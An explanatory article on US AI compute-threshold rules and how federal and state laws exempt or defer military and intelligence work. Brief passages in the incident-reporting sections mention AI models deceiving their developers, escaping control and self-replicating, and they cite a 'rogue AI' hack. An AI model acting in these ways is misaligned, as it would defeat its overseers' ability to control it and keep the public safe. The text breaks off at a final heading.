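# Military exemptions from AI compute rules and national security lobbying in the United States

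## Which compute rules exist in the United States

Compute rules are laws and orders that impose legal duties based on the amount of calculation that goes into an AI model, or on the chips that do the calculating. The United States has had only a few: a 2023 presidential order that the next president revoked, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and federal controls on exporting advanced chips. They apply mainly to companies' civilian work. The same companies' work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies often falls outside these duties, becomes subject to them later, or is not disclosed to the public. A military exemption is any legal wording that has one of these effects.

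No American law caps training compute, so the military has no cap to be exempt from. Some states do require companies to file documents about the models they train. The existing exemptions concern disclosure, testing and trade.

### What training compute measures

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. For a language model in which every weight takes part in every calculation, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13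 operations, or roughly 10^26, the number American lawmakers have settled on.

Lawmakers worry about a model's capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing a pathogen, but nobody can measure these before the model is trained. A developer does know its compute budget before training starts. Scaling laws link compute to capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes them as a predictable relationship between a model's inputs (compute, data and number of weights) and its performance.

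Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, made the case for compute thresholds to a working group that California's governor had convened. They wanted a measure that tracks risk, is hard to evade, makes it clear to companies whether the law covers them, and stays accurate over time. Compute does fairly well on all of these except the last, because better algorithms and chips keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. They advised using compute as a first filter, testing the capabilities of the models it catches, and having a competent body revise the threshold. They answered the objection that any such threshold is arbitrary by pointing out that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is arbitrary too.

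Evasion may be a bigger problem than that suggests. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that improve a model without adding much to its training total. A developer can fine-tune a finished model on further data, use an older model to teach a new one (which reduces training compute by up to about ten times), or enlarge a small trained model instead of starting afresh (which reduces it by 20 to 76 per cent). The fourth and most important technique is to use more compute on inference, the work a model does each time it answers. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one at the 10^26 line without having to be reported. They caution that their figures come from experiments that other researchers designed for other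 purposes, so the exact factors deserve little weight. Still, the techniques do seem to reduce the training compute needed, and leading models now do much of their reasoning while answering.

### Thresholds, caps and export controls

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. A company may train above it but must then report, publish or test. A compute cap would forbid training above a set amount. Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. For AI, the relevant goods are advanced chips. These controls affect how much compute other countries can assemble, but do not restrict an American company's training at home.

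The effect of a military exemption depends on whether it applies to a threshold or a cap. If a threshold exempts military work, a regulator or the public learns less about that work, but the military trains the same models it would have trained otherwise. An exemption from a cap would let the military train models larger than anyone else is allowed to train.

Caps on compute have so far only been proposed in bills. In December 2026, the California legislator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would set proportional limits on compute used for AI research and development, with possible absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance. Mowshowitz, a commentator who endorses the bill, thinks it would have been well outside the range of respectable opinion a year earlier. A second new bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

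### The reporting duty of 2023

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The companies had to describe

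- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and self-replication.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. At that rate, a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40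 per cent of the maximum, so the same work would take about a month. The cluster rule was meant to find machines that could train a model at the 10^26 threshold fairly quickly.

A president can require private companies to hand over records only if Congress has granted that power, and in 2023 Congress had passed no statute on frontier models. The order relied instead on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, described as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to secure the nation's defence. The drafters fitted section 4.2 to the Act by directing Commerce to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Under this wording, AI is a supply on which the country's defence depends, and a company's safety tests provide information about that supply.

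The Mercatus Center contrasted this legal basis with the broader worries behind the order, such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. That point is fair for the order as a whole but weaker for section 4.2, where the tests concern weapons, hacking and influence operations, all of which would worry a defence ministry with or without AI.

A separate part of section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden's message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, explained that this part rested on emergency economic powers and cited a continuing emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Every compute-based duty in the order therefore drew on a national security power. The order also required Commerce to consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National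 Intelligence, among others, when it redefined which models and clusters counted, so defence officials had a formal role in American compute rules from the start. The order does not show what those officials wanted, so it falls short of documenting influence, which would take a record of what they asked for, the text or decision that resulted, and a link between the two.

Because the reporting duty rested on an executive order, President Trump could end it by revoking Order 14110, which he did through Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Pistillo and Villalobos had found no known model above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, while around 20 appeared to exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The American duty also applied to companies that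 were only planning such a model, but it ended before any publicly known model had crossed the threshold.

The federal government has not replaced it with another mandatory rule. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, provides for government access to "covered frontier models" before their public release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that disclosure under the order is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

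### The state laws

California tried to put the 10^26 threshold into law before the federal order was revoked. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models above that threshold whose training cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asking in his veto message whether regulation should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that he called the new law a blueprint for other states.

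SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, including its intended uses and the restrictions on them. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments at each release, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers in both tiers are barred from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

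The law also closes one of the gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos found in the federal order by counting fine-tuning and later reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold. It still does not count compute used for inference.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage) and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Developers will therefore usually not have to report a break-in by a runaway AI agent that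 hurts nobody. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover that year's hack involving OpenAI, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially differed more from California's model than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, a week after Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. The version she signed covered developers based on how much they had spent on compute. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that when she signed it, she and the legislature's leaders had already agreed to replace this criterion with a revenue test of $500 million. She signed that amendment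 on March 27, 2026.

The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of California's law almost word for word, with the same 10^26. It is stricter in several places:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from the point at which they have good reason to believe that one has happened.
- A large developer that breaks its main duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.
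- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements by regulation.

New York also comes closer than California to making training conditional. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The rule is still a threshold rather than a licence, because the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the text gives the office no power to refuse a model for being too large. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company of that size. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by November 2026, when the state's attorney general announced a unit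 to enforce the act.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It mainly adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

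All three could lose much of their force if Congress passes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described it in December.

### Who has a stake in the rules

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, buys AI systems and writes its own policies for them. The intelligence agencies do the same but disclose far less. The Commerce Department issues export licences for chips and was to collect the reports under the 2023 order. It also promotes American industry abroad, which can conflict with refusing a licence. Export controls directly affect chipmakers' sales, above all Nvidia's. The state thresholds apply to the frontier laboratories, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic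 and Google that train the most capable models.

Defence contractors range from arms makers such as Lockheed Martin to software companies such as Palantir, and many of them build on models that a laboratory has already trained. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. On a plain reading, a contractor that adapts a laboratory's model for military use with modest further training falls outside both laws, even without a military exemption.

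## How a military exemption is written into a law

Drafters tend to create a military exemption by defining a term so that defence work falls outside it, or by keeping a duty in place but letting the company carry it out in private. They seldom label the clause a military exemption. The wording determines whether the public, a regulator or only the customer still learns about a military model.

### Excluding a purpose or a type of system

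The simplest method is to exempt AI systems by their purpose. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private firm. Because of the word "exclusively", a targeting system that only an army uses is outside the law, but if the police adopt the same system, their use of it is covered. The exemption mentions only AI systems, meaning finished products, and not the general-purpose models underneath them, to which the EU applies a separate compute threshold. On that wording, a laboratory that sells a model to the public still has a model provider's duties even if an army is one of its customers.

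The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, excluded only military purposes. The member states' governments widened the exclusion to defence and national security during the negotiations. They had a legal argument for this, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

The White House budget office uses a different test in its rules for federal agencies' own AI. Its memorandum M-24-10 (2024) and the Trump administration's replacement, M-25-21 (2025), both exempt AI that is part of a national security system. By statute, that means a federal computer system used for intelligence, code-breaking, military command or weapons, one critical to a military or intelligence mission, or one that handles classified information. Routine administrative systems such as payroll don't qualify just because the military depends on them. The current memorandum can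 therefore apply to a language model when it drafts letters for a Pentagon personnel office, but not when the same model sorts intercepted messages. The military's own AI rules cover that use instead.

A test based on the type of system is easier to apply than one based on purpose, since agencies already sort their systems by type for cybersecurity. But the agency that runs a system also decides, at least initially, whether it is exempt.

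### Excluding a kind of harm

The American frontier-model laws use neither test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no clause on weapons programmes or classified networks. Its main exemption is one line in the definition of "catastrophic risk". Besides a toll of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the definition requires the model to do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
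- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition then excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The same words appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that would create federal duties for frontier developers.

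This line shortens the list of dangers a company must address, but it does not exempt any company, model or contract. A developer that sells to the Pentagon must still write a safety framework and assess its models, but it can leave out what the Pentagon might lawfully do with them. In California, the line narrows the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk in the same way.

The exclusion probably matters most for cyber operations. Lawfully killing an enemy soldier in war is not murder, so the definition would leave out much of what an autonomous weapon does even without the exclusion. But the word "cyberattack" is not limited to unlawful acts. If the military ordered a model to disable an enemy's power grid and the model did so on its own, that would fit the definition well without the exclusion.

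The word "lawful" creates another difficulty, because a company would have to judge whether its customer's planned use is legal, often without knowing what the use is. The text also doesn't settle whether the risk counts if a model escapes control while the military is using it lawfully. The better reading is that it does, because the escape is the model's conduct and not an activity of the government, but a company's lawyers could argue the opposite.

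California's SB 53 repeats the exclusion in its whistleblower protections. The law covers certain safety employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, but an employee worried about a lawful military use cannot rely on that ground. Other protections still apply, including for reporting that the company has violated SB 53.

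### The FRONTIER Act's definitions

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released in June. *US HB9925* (2026), the bill's record on the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists a referral to two House committees on July 23 and no further action as of September. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

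The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and, like California's law, counts later fine-tuning towards it. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is odd because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

A developer's duties increase with its size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Most of the reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill gives the Secretary of Defense no role, whereas President Biden's 2023 order required Commerce to consult the Pentagon on which models to cover.

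Limits on who a law covers can also work as an exemption. New York defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so a federal agency that trained its own model would not be a developer under the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" but does not define "entity". That wording surely includes a company that sells a model to the Pentagon and probably excludes an agency that trains one for its own use, though the bill does not directly state the exclusion.

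### Deferred and redacted reports

Section 4(d) of the FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions, and the methods and results of its risk assessments. Paragraph (3) lets the developer defer publication for a deployment under "confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security". The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary before or when the confidential deployment begins, and must publish it once it deploys the model without those obligations.

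There is a reasonable case for this clause. The bill counts giving a model to any third party as deployment, so without a deferral, a company would have to announce a new model on the day an intelligence agency received it. Foreign governments would then learn roughly when the United States had acquired a new capability. The deferral avoids this, and a civilian regulator still receives the risk assessment before the military starts work, which no mandatory federal rule requires today.

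The clause also sets no time limit, so a model that only ever runs on classified networks never gets a public report. Nobody has to approve the deferral. The clause lists "security" alongside "national security", which suggests a company could also use the clause for a confidential release to a bank or power company.

Section 4(f) lets a developer redact parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

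Sending that copy addresses part of a criticism made a month earlier by Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group. OpenAI had proposed a federal framework that would let companies make "appropriate redactions" for security and trade secrets. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objected that these categories were broad enough to cover almost anything. She wanted a regulator to receive the full version and someone to rule on disputed redactions. The FRONTIER Act creates a dispute process only for reports by independent assessors, which apply to very large developers. For the transparency reports, it lets Commerce decide whether to set standards for justifying redactions.

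### What still reaches the Commerce Department

Under the FRONTIER Act, secrecy from the public would mostly not mean secrecy from Commerce. The department would receive

- the transparency report on every new frontier model, including reports that the public cannot yet see;
- reports of critical safety incidents, within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that one has happened;
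- a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from large developers' internal use of their models;
- a report on each very large developer at least every six months, from an independent verification organisation, which is a private assessor that Commerce licenses.

The bill's incident reporting requirement is broader than its state equivalents, because developers would have to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Neither kind of incident depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, so the exclusion for lawful federal activity does not exempt them. If a foreign spy copied the weights from a military network, the developer would have to tell Commerce once it learned of the theft. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports, and the bill has no exception for incidents on federal systems.

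The bill is less clear about how any of this would work with classified facts. It requires Commerce to restrict incident reports to staff who need to know, but it does not set up a classified channel for companies. It lets a developer impose security restrictions on its annual auditor to protect national security, but the equivalent clause for independent verification organisations mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information. The ordinary rules on security clearances would presumably fill the gap, and an assessor shut out of classified work would have to note the limitation in its report.

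Section 5 exempts the assessors' reports from FOIA, the law that lets anyone request federal records. Section 4 has no such clause for the deferred transparency reports, so Commerce could withhold them only under one of FOIA's general exemptions, such as those for classified information and trade secrets.

### Emergency orders and the override of state law

The sections after section 5 contain no separate military exclusion, but two of them affect military work.

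Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and can lapse sooner after a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day. Because the power depends on catastrophic risk, the Secretary could not use it to stop a lawful military operation. The Secretary could use it against a model that was about to escape its developer's control, even if the Pentagon relied on that model. The Secretary may limit an order to particular users or purposes, so an order could exempt military users or cut them off.

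The order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer. Courts usually presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, so a federal agency that already had a copy of the weights could probably keep running the model.

Section 8 is also the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop the Pentagon from using its own powers for this purpose, but not from acting for other reasons, such as a contract dispute.

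Section 9 bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. The override has no expiry date, unlike the three-year override in the June draft.

### Where the state laws differ

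Neither California nor New York lets a company defer a transparency report because the deployment is secret. Both states allow redactions that are "necessary" to protect national security. The company must keep the unredacted text for five years but does not have to send it to the state, so a redaction hides information from the regulator as well as the public unless the regulator obtains it in some other way.

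California's SB 53 has a clause that could matter more than any of these. Under section 5(d), the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and any federal agency, military or civilian. The wording is fairly narrow, because a company that is forbidden only to mention a classified project can still report on the model and leave the project out. But if the contract forbids the company to reveal that the model exists, the contract conflicts with the act and the company does not have to report on the model. The agency and the company write the contract, so they can largely decide how far the exemption extends.

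New York's list of exceptions has no equivalent. It covers academic research at the state's universities and a public computing consortium.

### The constitutional limit on the states

Besides lobbying, another possible reason for these clauses is that states have limited power over federal activity. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has barred states from taxing or controlling federal operations, a rule known as intergovernmental immunity. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it held that Maryland could not require a post office driver to hold a state licence for his work. If California tried to regulate how the Air Force uses a language model, it would almost certainly lose in court for the same reason.

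Companies that supply the government get less protection. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld state rules that made out-of-state suppliers label liquor bound for military bases and report their shipments every month. A state can therefore apply a reporting rule to a military supplier if the rule does not discriminate against the federal government or obstruct its work. But a state cannot single out federal contractors for harsher treatment. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court unanimously struck down a workers' compensation law because it applied only to people working for the federal government at a nuclear site.

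State licensing requirements are more open to legal challenge than reporting requirements. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a contractor building on an Air Force base. A company doing only federal work might use that case to challenge New York's requirement to keep a disclosure statement on file.

These cases mostly explain the state exclusions. California could probably have required companies to assess the risks of selling to the military, since that regulates the seller. It instead excluded all lawful federal activity, which went somewhat further than the Constitution required, perhaps to avoid a lawsuit. The contract clause is closer to the constitutional minimum, because a state cannot force a company to break a valid federal contract.

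None of this explains why the FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion, since Congress can regulate federal agencies and their suppliers. The most likely explanation is that its drafters copied the line along with the rest of the state definition. They may also have wanted to keep the bill away from the committees that oversee the military. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, not to Armed Services.

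### Who asked for the clauses

For these clauses, the public record mostly shows when the text changed and seldom why, which falls short of documented influence.

SB 53 changed a good deal in the summer of 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key parts of the bill to the expert working group that Governor Newsom had set up. In July, Senator Scott Wiener called the new text a working draft and invited feedback, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Later amendments were substantial enough that an Assembly committee heard the bill again on September 11, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Neither Wiener, in his invitation, nor the chair, in opening remarks at that hearing, named anyone who wanted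 the federal-activity exclusion or the contract clause.

Influence over the law's text is better documented in New York. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed to replace much of the bill's text. This comes close to documenting that the governor influenced the text as a whole. The exclusion for lawful federal activity probably came with the rest of California's wording, and if so, nobody in New York had to ask for it.

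The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act invited the public to email comments on their June draft, according to a law firm's review, Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). One sponsor, Representative Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill, but did not link anyone to a specific clause (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In June, OpenAI asked Congress to build on the state laws, override them, and allow redactions for security. The FRONTIER Act does all three, but the state laws already allowed such redactions, so the match is weak evidence that OpenAI's request produced section 4(f).

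The origin of the deferral in section 4(d)(3) is unclear. It has no model in the transparency rules of California or New York. Trahan's summary mentions the exclusion for lawful federal activity and the redactions but not the deferral, and the sponsors' announcement also omits it. The deferral would benefit frontier laboratories with classified customers and the agencies that buy from them, but any claim about who wanted it is an inference from who benefits.

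### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and gives it first to a classified military network. The company is big enough to count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. The table compares what the company would have to do under that bill, if Congress passed it and its deadlines had arrived, with what it has to do now under California's SB 53. The two columns are alternatives, since the federal law would displace California's.

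| What happens | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | Applies: published safety framework, yearly audit, outside assessor and registration. No duty to report the training run. | Applies: published safety framework. No duty to report the training run. |
| Its staff use the model internally | Applies: risk summaries go to Commerce. | Applies: risk summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. |
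| The military receives it mainly to evaluate it | No transparency report yet, because this is not deployment. | The same. |
| The military puts it to work on the classified network | Deferred: Commerce gets the transparency report at once and the public waits. | Applies: the company must publish, with redactions. The duty vanishes where the federal contract strictly conflicts with it. |
| The military uses it in a lawful cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage | Vanishes: the harm is not a catastrophic risk. | The same. |
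| A spy steals the weights from the network and nobody is hurt | Applies: the company tells Commerce within 72 hours of learning of it. | No report. |
| The company releases the model to the public | The deferred report becomes due, with any redactions. | A report is due if the company has not already published one. |

Under all three laws, handing over a model for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment. A long military trial could therefore delay even the confidential report to Commerce, and none of the laws limits how long an evaluation may last.

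Another gap could open if the company then adapts the model for military work. The FRONTIER Act requires a new transparency report for a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill does not count risks from lawful federal activity as catastrophic. If the adaptation only makes the model better at lawful military hacking, the company could argue that it needs no new assessment, so it has made no substantial modification and owes no new report, even to Commerce. The bill tells Commerce to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, and those criteria could close the gap.

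## The separate rules for military and intelligence AI

Defenders of military exemptions usually argue that other rules govern the exempt systems. The strength of that argument depends on what those rules require, and on whether anyone checks compliance, publishes the results or can enforce the rules from outside the executive branch.

From October 2024 to June 2026, a detailed public framework covered AI in national security systems, though agencies mostly oversaw their own compliance. President Trump then replaced it with a memorandum that sets out principles and leaves most of the detail to later policies. Neither uses a compute threshold. Both regulate how agencies use AI, so training a model with 10^26 operations on an agency's own machines would not by itself trigger any duty.

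### The 2024 framework

President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. It directed agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered a companion document on managing the risks, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). On paper, almost every federal use of AI had to follow either this framework or the budget office's rules for ordinary systems. The main exceptions were basic research and trials of products an agency was only considering buying.

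The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits;
- infer a person's emotions from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason such as staff health;
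- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

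Some of these bans added little. The law already barred agencies from "unlawfully" suppressing speech, and the casualty rule sets a condition on use rather than banning it. The limits on inferring emotions and on nuclear decisions were more substantial.

Most of the framework dealt with "high-impact" uses, such as tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that spreads by itself. Agencies could continue these uses if they followed twelve practices. An agency first had to write an assessment of the system's purpose, expected benefits, data quality and possible failures, and was not supposed to proceed unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions, obtain an evaluation from someone outside the development team where practicable, train the operators,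 and keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system for up to a year, and renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, gravely damage national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The last ground is broad, and the agency decided whether it applied. But the officer had to consult privacy or other relevant officials and notify the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence community also had to publish the number of waivers every year. Breaking Defense (2024) fairly described the policy as regulating sensitive uses more than banning them.

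Agencies had until April 22, 2025, to start following the twelve practices. That deadline fell three months into Trump's second term, so his administration was responsible for carrying out the framework, which it later scrapped.

### What replaced it in June 2026

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four pillars:

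- Adoption: agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where that is unsuitable.
- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test them, and suppliers must not be able to disable or materially change them without the government's approval.
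- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

Most of the working rules were to come later. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for these systems, had until September 3, 2026, to issue a governance policy with the White House budget office. A classified annex was due the same day (NSM-25 also had one). Standard testing methods and a joint risk strategy were due by October 3. It is unclear whether the agencies met these deadlines.

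The governance policy matters most. NSPM-11 requires it to include reporting requirements and to match the civilian rules in memorandum M-25-21 as far as appropriate. That memorandum, from the Office of Management and Budget, still requires impact assessments and testing for high-impact AI, so a policy that followed it closely could restore much of the 2024 framework. M-25-21 exempts national security systems, and the framework that used to cover them is gone. Until the new policy exists, they are covered only by NSPM-11's general language, whatever policies each agency keeps, and ordinary law.

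NSPM-11 directed White House officials to produce a roadmap by September 3 for giving every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities and a test range. NSM-25 had also directed agencies to plan for facilities that could run frontier models. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report large training runs and new clusters, but neither memorandum requires agencies to report theirs to anyone.

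Both memoranda also provide for waivers that last up to a year. A waiver under NSM-25 released an agency from a safety practice. NSPM-11, the 2026 memorandum, lists no specific safety practices, so it has no waivers for them. Its waivers instead let an agency keep working with a company whose contract it would otherwise have to end, and the agency must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

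| Duty | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned uses | Nine listed uses. Agency oversight officials check and report misuse internally. | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads check. No duty to publish. |
| Assess risks before use | A written assessment for each high-impact use. The agency checks. Not public. | None in the memorandum, though the governance policy may add one. |
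| Test systems | Realistic tests before each high-impact use. The agency checks. Results not public. | Tests across all systems. The agency checks. The methods may become public, but there is no duty to publish results. |
| Justify safety waivers | The chief AI officer reports each one to the White House. The public gets a yearly count. | No equivalent. |
| List high-impact uses | A yearly inventory for the national security adviser. Not public. | No equivalent in the memorandum. |
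| Report on oversight | A report at least once a year, public as far as secrecy allows. | No equivalent in the memorandum. |

The new memorandum is broader than the framework in one respect, because it requires testing for AI systems in general, while the framework required it only for high-impact uses and those affecting federal staff.

Nobody outside the executive branch can enforce the duties in the table. Both memoranda end with the same standard clause, which denies everyone the right to enforce them in court. A person whom an AI system wrongly labelled a terrorist could sue under the Constitution or a statute, but could not win by showing that the agency had skipped its risk assessment. Congress can hold hearings or withhold money, but only if it learns that something has gone wrong.

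### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

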